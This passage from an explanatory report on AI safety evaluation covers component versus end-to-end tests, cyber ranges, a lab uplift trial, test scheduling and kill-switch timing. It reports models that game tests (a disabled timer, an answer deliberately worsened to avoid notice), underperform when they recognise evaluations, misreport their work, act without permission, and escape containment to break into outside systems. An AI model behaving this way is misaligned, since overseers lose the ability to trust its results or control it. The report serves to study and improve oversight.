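The researchers could compare the methods only on tasks where the agents succeeded often enough for 100 full runs to give a useful figure, but the methods are meant for tasks where success is much rarer. The experiment doesn't show how large the error would be on those tasks. The cause of the error doesn't depend on the age of the models, though, and a more capable agent will probably find more routes that the evaluators left out. Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators adapt other techniques that scientists in fields such as chemistry already use to estimate rare events.

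### Agents that keep their progress

Even if the milestones are correct, an evaluator has to know what happens after the agent fails. To work out how much this matters, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluation in which an agent fails every run at every milestone, and asks how many attempts in real use the developer could safely allow on that evidence.

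They compared two extremes. In one, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as when a break-in sets off an alarm and the defenders reset everything. In the other, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure uses up only one attempt, meaning one try at one milestone.

If a task has four milestones and an agent has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts depends heavily on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is about 1.8%, which is about 19,000 times higher even though the agent is equally good at every step in both cases.

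Whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure also affects what an evaluator can conclude when the agent fails every test. Suppose an evaluator runs each of four milestones ten times and the agent fails all 40 runs. The developer wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is no more than 1%. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts if failure erases all progress (185 by a more exact computer calculation), but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

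The limit of 10 attempts is easy to check. At this level of confidence, 40 failures are still compatible with an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. Such an agent has a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in 10 attempts and a 1.2% chance in 11, so 11 attempts are too many. In 100 attempts, the chance is about 98%. So even after an agent fails 40 times out of 40, an evaluator can't rule out that it would almost certainly finish a campaign of 100 attempts.

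AI agents that save files, keep notes and leave programs running are closer to the second case than the first. The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that, whatever happened in earlier attempts, the agent's chance of reaching a milestone is never higher than it was in the evaluation. The evaluation doesn't test this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures or skips a milestone could break it.

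### Single hacking exercises and simulated networks

Evaluators can run both kinds of test for hacking, because they can build a whole network and let a model attack it. UK AISI has narrow hacking exercises and also simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, such as "The Last Ones".

At the end of 2025, the ranges were much harder for the models than single exercises. By then, AISI had seen a model complete an expert-level exercise, which usually requires ten years of experience. But on one nine-stage range, AISI reported results for only the first three stages, and the models rarely completed the second and third.

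In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But it never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network with industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't measure how well it could attack the equipment.

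The second range remained unsolved for about a month. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 runs and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

An evaluator could not have calculated these results by multiplying exercise scores. If Mythos Preview had passed each of the 32 steps 73% of the time, independently and with one try at each, it would have finished about one run in 24,000. To finish 30% of runs under the same assumptions, it would have to pass each step about 96% of the time. The individual steps were probably easier than the expert exercises, and the model could retry after a failure.

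Exercise scores put the models in roughly the right order. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Only the first two finished the range. But three models are too few to show that a particular score, such as 60%, marks the point where a model can take over a network.

The exercises soon became too easy to be much use as a guide. By May, AISI had only six exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute couldn't calculate the length of task the models could handle. Some passes may also be misleading, since AISI announced in July that it had found models cheating in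 all its evaluations of hacking ability.

### When the exercises no longer separate the models

By the autumn, two models with similar exercise scores could have completely different results on a whole network. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single challenges. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for both models on its hardest range so far, which has stronger defenses and no route in that the designers planted on purpose. The first three rows below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

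| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy: whole network | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Mathur reports the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that a twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

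The comparison is indirect because different organizations ran the two kinds of test, and the single challenges were not steps taken from Zero Energy. Still, small differences between high scores can greatly change how often an agent completes a long task. An agent that passes each step 94% of the time completes 30 independent steps in 16% of runs, and one that passes each step 99% of the time completes them in 74%. An evaluator with a few dozen exercises can hardly tell these two agents apart.

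In the row on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of the challenges. This weakness didn't limit the whole attack because, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them. Evasion might be necessary against a company with a good security team, so the evaluator has to decide which defenses the real target would have before treating any failed step as a limit on the attack.

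A mistake in setting up Zero Energy's network also made the attack easier by giving the models access to internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. So even this test covered only part of a real attack. Mathur reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

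Irregular had found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. A reader of that assessment alone could easily have expected the model to fail on Zero Energy, though the two organizations may have hardened their targets differently.

Cost is a weak reason to rely on single exercises here. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. On the older ranges, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Specialists need much longer to build a realistic range, but once it exists, an evaluator can run the whole attack on every important model.

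### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The other main question is whether a model can help a person do something dangerous. Here the evidence points the other way, since results are strong on written steps but weak in practice.

On written tests, the models look very helpful. AISI asked models and specialists with doctorates how to fix experiments that had gone wrong. The specialists scored 44%, and the best models' scores were almost 90% higher than the specialists'. In another AISI study, the odds that people without a scientific background wrote a workable plan for a laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on a range of written and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on one test that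 required long answers about virology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Participants received goals without instructions, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked.

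The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

The models may have helped with single tasks. For growing cells, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical analysis, which suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success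 less likely) to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These results are not independent, because they came from the same people working through the same procedures. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if the models help only with starting. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

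Scoring only the steps would have shown a consistent benefit from the models, while scoring only the three core tasks would have shown none. This is most likely because the models helped people start and get further, but not often enough past the hardest parts. In the DNA task, for example, people with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents.

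Written tests also leave out much of what laboratory work requires. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show a novice how to handle a dish of cells without contaminating it, which is hard to learn from text. Experts wrote most of the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

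The trial wasn't a complete end-to-end test either. The researchers had already equipped the laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another, so participants didn't have to obtain materials or carry their own results through the whole procedure, as someone acting alone would have to.

### Three replies to the trial

The trial may have been too small to detect the effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

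This reply is correct, but the trial is still evidence against a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should never treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Instead, they should decide beforehand how large an effect would be dangerous, then test whether the true effect is smaller. The paper's example of a dangerous effect is a fivefold improvement. In the trial, the 95% range for the effect on the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI. A fivefold increase is therefore very unlikely for those people and those models, but a doubling remains possible. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people might try.

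Another reply is that novices used the models badly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph of the cells might have brought better advice, and some people hardly used the models at all. They had received four hours of training. But in the cell-growing task, the people who used the models most did no better than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that more use would have been enough. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison shows whether more use helps, because people chose how much to use the models. More motivated people may ask more questions and also work more carefully, while people who are struggling may ask more questions too.

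The most serious objection to the trial is that its models are old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. The trial is good evidence that written scores in mid-2025 exaggerated the practical help available to novices, but weak evidence about how much help a novice would get in December 2026.

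Trials of this size take months, so new models will keep coming out before the results are in. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how a model's benchmark scores relate to how much it helps people, then estimating that help for new models from their scores. These estimates would serve as screening, and researchers would run new trials as spot checks and whenever an estimate passed a limit. But the method needs trials on several generations of models, and Hong and colleagues' trial, the largest public one, covers roughly one.

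They also suggest that a proxy task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. This is a modest requirement, equivalent to a correlation of just over 0.5, and a test that barely met it would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Too high for people, too low for agents

Step tests therefore tend to overstate how much a model helps a person, because the person still has to ask the right question, recognize a bad answer and do the physical work. But they tend to understate what a persistent agent achieves on its own, since it can try again, keep its progress and take a route that the evaluators never tested.

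A model's failure on written questions about a procedure, even with good elicitation, is fairly reassuring because such a model is unlikely to help a novice much. A pass only shows that a trial with people would be worth running. For an agent, failure on a single step is less reassuring, even after many attempts, unless the evaluator has also looked for ways around the step. Failure in a realistic run of the whole task is better evidence, although within about a month Mythos Preview's failure on "Cooling Tower" no longer indicated what its successor could do.

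Both kinds of step test are also becoming less useful for showing that a model is safe, because models now pass them. By the end of 2025, every leading model that AISI tested did better than the specialists at fixing failed experiments, and by May 2026 the best models were solving nearly all of the institute's longest hacking exercises. Step tests can show that a model is unable to do the whole task only while it still fails a necessary step, so once it passes every step, the developer has to test the whole task.

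## Setting the schedule: how often to run the end-to-end test and what forces an early one

Chemical plants have a similar scheduling problem with emergency shutdown valves. A valve may stay open for years, and a fault that would prevent it from closing remains hidden until someone tests the valve or needs it. Closing it completely interrupts production, so operators often move it only partway and run the full test less frequently. The partial test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would stop the flow. Engineers have a formula for how well this combination works, and AI developers can use it too if they can measure its inputs.

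### The formula for partial tests

Emerson Exchange 365's *Partial Stroke Test for Final Elements* gives the formula for valves. In the terms used for AI systems, it becomes:

average chance of an undetected fault ≈ C × λ × Tp / 2 + (1 − C) × λ × Tf / 2

C is the coverage of the component tests, and λ is the number of new hidden faults per year. Tp is the time between component tests and Tf the time between end-to-end tests, both in years. The first term covers faults that the component tests catch, and the second covers those that remain undetected until the end-to-end test. Each interval is halved, as in the reactor calculation, because a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average.

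Suppose the insurer's agent develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5. The insurer runs component tests every week and the end-to-end test every six months. If coverage is 90%, the formula gives:

0.9 × 0.5 × (1/52) / 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.004 + 0.013 ≈ 1.7%

The agent therefore has an undetected fault for about six days in an average year. Other schedules give these results:

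| Coverage | Component tests | End-to-end test | Average chance of an undetected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Never | Every six months | 12.5% |
| 90% | Weekly | Every six months | 1.7% |
| 90% | Daily | Every six months | 1.3% |
| 90% | Weekly | Yearly | 2.9% |
| 90% | Weekly | Never, over three years of service | 7.9% |
| 60% | Weekly | Every six months | 5.3% |

The coverage of the component tests matters far more than how often they run. Running them seven times as often reduces the figure only from 1.7% to 1.3%, because most of the remaining risk comes from faults they can't detect. If coverage is really 60% and not 90%, the figure triples. Control Global's *SIS* (2018), an article on safety systems in process plants, calls it bad engineering practice to make up for poor coverage by running partial tests more often. It recommends finding the untested failure modes and reducing them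 to an acceptable level, which typically means coverage above 95%.

The insurer can also use the formula to find how long it can wait between end-to-end tests. If it will accept having an undetected fault 2% of the time, it can wait seven and a half months at 90% coverage, but only two months at 60%.

The formula counts only hidden faults, so a developer can reduce λ by making faults obvious. If the insurer's filter crashes and messages go out unchecked, the fault could go unnoticed until the next test. But if the system sends only messages the filter has approved, a crash stops all messages, and staff will notice within minutes.

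A hidden fault in a valve, like a leak in a reactor containment, does no harm until the equipment is needed, but a hidden fault in the insurer's agent can do harm at once. The 1.7% is also an average over many years. Most years would have no fault that the component tests miss, but one that did occur would last three months on average and could last six. The insurer therefore has to look beyond the average and decide whether it could tolerate six months of misdirected medical records.

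### How many paired results are enough

According to Control Global, plant engineers commonly make an educated guess at their tests' coverage, the share of hidden faults the tests reveal, because they have no recognized way to calculate it easily. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, notes that risk calculations typically assume that tests reveal every hidden fault, and that real tests sometimes don't.

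An AI developer can estimate coverage better by running both kinds of test on the same versions of a system and counting how many of the faults found by the end-to-end tests were also caught by the component tests. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of faults, not the number of paired tests. In the earlier example of 200 versions, the component tests caught 15 of 20 faults, which gives an estimate of 75%, but with so few faults the 95% range runs from about 51% to 91%. To meet the 2% target, the insurer could wait about three months between end-to-end tests if coverage were 75%, but only about seven weeks if it were 51%. The insurer should assume 51% until it has more data.

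To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least a certain level, the component tests must catch every one of this many faults:

| Coverage to be shown | Faults needed, with no misses | Pairs needed if one version in ten is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 290 |
| 95% | 59 | About 590 |
| 99% | 299 | About 2,990 |

The first row follows from 0.9²⁹ being just under 0.05. A good set of component tests can easily fail this standard by bad luck, since one with a true coverage of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 faults. If it misses one, the insurer needs 46 faults in total to reach the same conclusion.

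An agent that develops one fault every two years would take 58 years to develop 29. The insurer can collect faults faster by testing unreleased versions of the agent. It can also plant them, for instance by disconnecting the converter that makes attachments readable. But people can plant only the faults they have thought of, so coverage measured with planted faults is probably too high.

The insurer must also run the end-to-end test on versions that passed the component tests. If it ran the full test only after an alarm, it would never find a fault that the component tests missed, and their coverage would appear to be 100%. Testing a random sample of the passes helps, but a small sample can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example, five of the 155 versions that passed were faulty, and a random sample of 31 would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

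### What a clean end-to-end test leaves open

The calculation so far assumes that the end-to-end test finds every fault, which isn't true even for valves. In a worked example from exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, a valve has 1,100 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours after partial testing, and the full test reveals only 308 of them, or 28%. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* distinguishes partial tests, which leave something out by design, from imperfect tests, which miss faults because of the test conditions or how the test is carried out. End-to-end tests of AI systems are imperfect in this sense.

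Suppose the insurer's end-to-end test finds only 80% of the faults that the component tests miss, and the rest remain for the agent's three years of service. With weekly component tests at 90% coverage and an end-to-end test every six months, the chance of an undetected fault is 2.9%, compared with 1.7% if the end-to-end test were perfect. A perfect end-to-end test run once a year would also give 2.9%.

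The simplest limit on what a test can show is the number of runs. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. If the insurer runs 3,000 test letters and no record goes to the wrong person, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 200 misdirected records a year at 200,000 letters a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 letters without a failure.

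The same limit applies to tests for dangerous abilities, which usually have far fewer runs. A model that fails a simulated network attack ten times out of ten could still succeed about a quarter of the time. (For so few runs 3/n is slightly too high, and the exact limit is 26%.)

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Testers also disagreed about the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, while two outside groups got different results: SecureBio found both gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, but the groups used different tests, which could also explain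 the disagreement.

Test awareness is especially troublesome for anyone who relies on paired results, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test will pass both the component tests and the end-to-end test. The results will agree perfectly, and the developer will calculate a high coverage figure that doesn't reflect how the model behaves in real use. The insurer can look for this by mixing test letters into the ordinary mail and by checking a random sample of the agent's real replies.

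Models may also cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once it was hard enough, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Another agent, told to make a program run faster, instead disabled the clock that timed it. A test that records only the final result would count this as a success. Cheating doesn't always produce a suspiciously good score either, since one model that had obtained the answer key deliberately made its answer worse to avoid notice. Cheating is much less common on easier tasks, but a long end-to-end test is often the hardest task a model faces, so someone should read at least a sample of the transcripts.

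Finally, the test setting is usually simpler than the real one. In a study published in May 2026, METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for ways a model could start running copies of itself without permission. He found weaknesses in the company's monitoring and in the permissions agents inherit from employees. Because these weaknesses were in the company's systems, even a very thorough laboratory test of the model would have missed them.

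Limited real use can expose some failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that went into restricted use inside the company. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. This worked because the model had few users and the company could withdraw it quickly. Relying on limited use would be reckless where a failure could do serious harm the first time it happened.

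For dangerous abilities, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that testers have noticed a model crossing a danger threshold is:

1 − e^(−r × d)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model's ability has passed the threshold. At the threshold, the chance of detection is zero. Suppose d is measured in months of progress at today's pace and r is 0.5. The chance that testers have noticed the crossing is then 63% after two months' progress beyond the threshold and 95% after six. A developer should therefore set its own limit some way below the level it considers dangerous.

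### Changes that cancel earlier results

A schedule based on past results assumes that the system stays roughly the same. Any of the following changes can make earlier pairs of component and end-to-end results unreliable:

| Change | Example at the insurer | Why old pairs may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor replaces the model | It may make mistakes that the old one never made |
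| New harness | The agent now keeps notes between letters | An error in one letter can affect later ones |
| New tool | The agent can create encrypted archives | The filter may be unable to read the output |
| New permission | The agent can make payments without approval | A reviewer no longer stands behind the filter |
| Longer tasks | The agent works on a claim for two days | It has more chances to find a way around a restriction |
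| New user group | The insurer opens the agent to law firms | Rare kinds of letter become common |

A new model needs the most caution because a newer version isn't always safer. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The new version was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. A developer relying on the previous model's end-to-end results would not have expected either change.

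According to OpenAI, the model for long tasks spent an hour looking for a weakness in its test environment so that it could upload its work to a public website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, which is partly why the restriction on uploading had held in earlier tests.

Some test results remain valid after these changes. Tests of the message tool's rule on policy numbers still count after a model update, because the rule doesn't depend on the model. When the users change, the insurer can keep its results for each kind of letter and recalculate the coverage for the new mix. It can't do this for kinds of letter it has never tested.

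The formula assumes that faults appear at random times, but many arrive with updates, so it also matters whether the test runs before or after an update. Suppose all the insurer's faults come with two model updates a year, and it runs the end-to-end test in the week before each update. A fault that the component tests miss will then last nearly six months, twice as long as the formula assumes. If the insurer instead runs the test on each updated model before releasing it, the cost is the same and customers should never meet a fault that the test can detect.

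Developers who update a system every few days can't run a full test each time. They can run a few dozen tasks from start to finish after every change to look for large errors, and save the full test for the changes listed in the table.

### What company policies and the EU code require

Most large AI developers have written policies on when to test for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve safety policies and found that nine covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. Companies typically test during training, before release and after release.

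The three best-known policies in that comparison all use some form of screening. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, quick assessments checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one comprehensively assessed. A new comprehensive assessment was due if automated tests showed progress equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or if six months of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy used early-warning tests with an alert level set low enough to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level between rounds of tests. Setting the alert level this low provides the safety margin required in the model by Bova and colleagues.

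Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework paired in-depth reviews with automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

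Those were the versions in force in December 2025, and such policies change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, although in November the company still used the High and Critical levels to classify GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone citing one of these policies as a reason to skip a test should check the current text.

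The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a schedule of partial and full tests. Developers that sign it run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full risk assessments. They define the trigger points for these evaluations, for example by time, training compute or user access. OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must revise a report sooner if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations increase the risk.

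These triggers match several of the changes in the table above, which is encouraging. A fixed six-month limit is harder to defend. By the partial-test formula, the right interval depends on coverage, so six months may be too cautious for one developer and far too long for another. It also depends on how fast models improve. If that pace doubles, six months will bring as much change as a year did before.

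OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) bases the timing of tests on stages instead of dates. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it moves to the next. The advantage is that tests happen just before the model gains new users and permissions. A model that stays in one stage for a long time while its tools and tasks change would still need a schedule of its own.

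### OpenAI's containment tests and the 35-second limit

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the closed environments in which it trains new ones. The attacking models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is an end-to-end test of containment because they can choose any route, including one that nobody listed. But if a model held back, the containment would look stronger than it is.

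The company had good reason to test more than the walls. In the September 2026 incident described earlier, when a model in training reached the internet and the automatic stop failed, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. It later introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a job's access to model output. Each part of the response has its own time limit or target:

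| Part of the response | Limit or target | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | Within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | Within 15 minutes |
| Staff decide whether to stop the job | Pause if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Review began three minutes later |
| Output stops | Within 35 seconds of the order | About two and a half hours later, by hand |

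Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the two 30-minute figures, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the times for the alert and the review. The monitor and the reviewer were both quick, but after the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have been stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

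The 35-second limit is only a component-level result. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the clock starts only when the order to stop reaches Control Room, so the limit excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The targets add up to a little over an hour from the moment a concern surfaces. An agent could do a lot in that time, and the concern may not surface immediately.

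OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the record of an incident in which agents escaped their test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is useful, but the test resembles offline tests of self-driving cars, because the recorded agents couldn't react to the monitor and nobody had to decide whether to stop them.

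A company could measure the whole chain by staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty and timing it from the first forbidden action to the last output. The insurer, for example, could send an invented customer's record to an address it controls and time how long its staff take to notice and switch off the agent.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if the system itself fails. This makes testing easier because that kind of failure is obvious immediately, without a test.

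### A decision procedure

A developer who is considering running the end-to-end test less often can work through these steps:

1. Decide how much harm an undetected fault could do before the next end-to-end test. If even one occurrence would be intolerable, run the full test before every release and use component tests only as an addition.
2. List the failure paths and estimate from the incident log how often new types appear. If they appear often, stop here and keep the current schedule.
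3. Run both kinds of test on the same versions, including versions that pass the component tests, until the end-to-end tests have found at least 29 faults.
4. Calculate the interval from the low end of the range for coverage, and allow for faults that the end-to-end test misses.
5. Write down which changes will force an early end-to-end test, and who can order one. Do this before a release is waiting.
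6. Keep running the end-to-end test on a random sample of versions that pass, and compare both kinds of test with a sample of real use.

Few developers will get past the third step soon. Until they do, they can use component tests to find faults early and to decide what to examine more closely, but they have no sound basis for running the end-to-end test less often.

A substitution is most clearly failing when an end-to-end test finds a serious fault after the component tests have passed. After one such miss, the developer should return to the shorter interval until someone has found the cause and added a test for it. With 90% coverage and a fault every two years, the insurer would expect a miss about once in 20 years, so two misses in one year would almost certainly mean that its figures were wrong.

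Other signs appear earlier. Customers or outside researchers may report faults before the developer's own tests find them. Component scores may keep rising while results on whole tasks stay the same, which suggests that the developer is improving only what it measures. A component test that hasn't found a problem for months may have become too easy. Models may mention more often in their reasoning that they are being tested. Outside testers may also get results very different from the developer's.

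Managers are most likely to overlook a warning sign in their own team's behavior, such as postponing the end-to-end test because the last few found nothing, or dropping the random sample to save money. The company then has no way of learning that its coverage has fallen.
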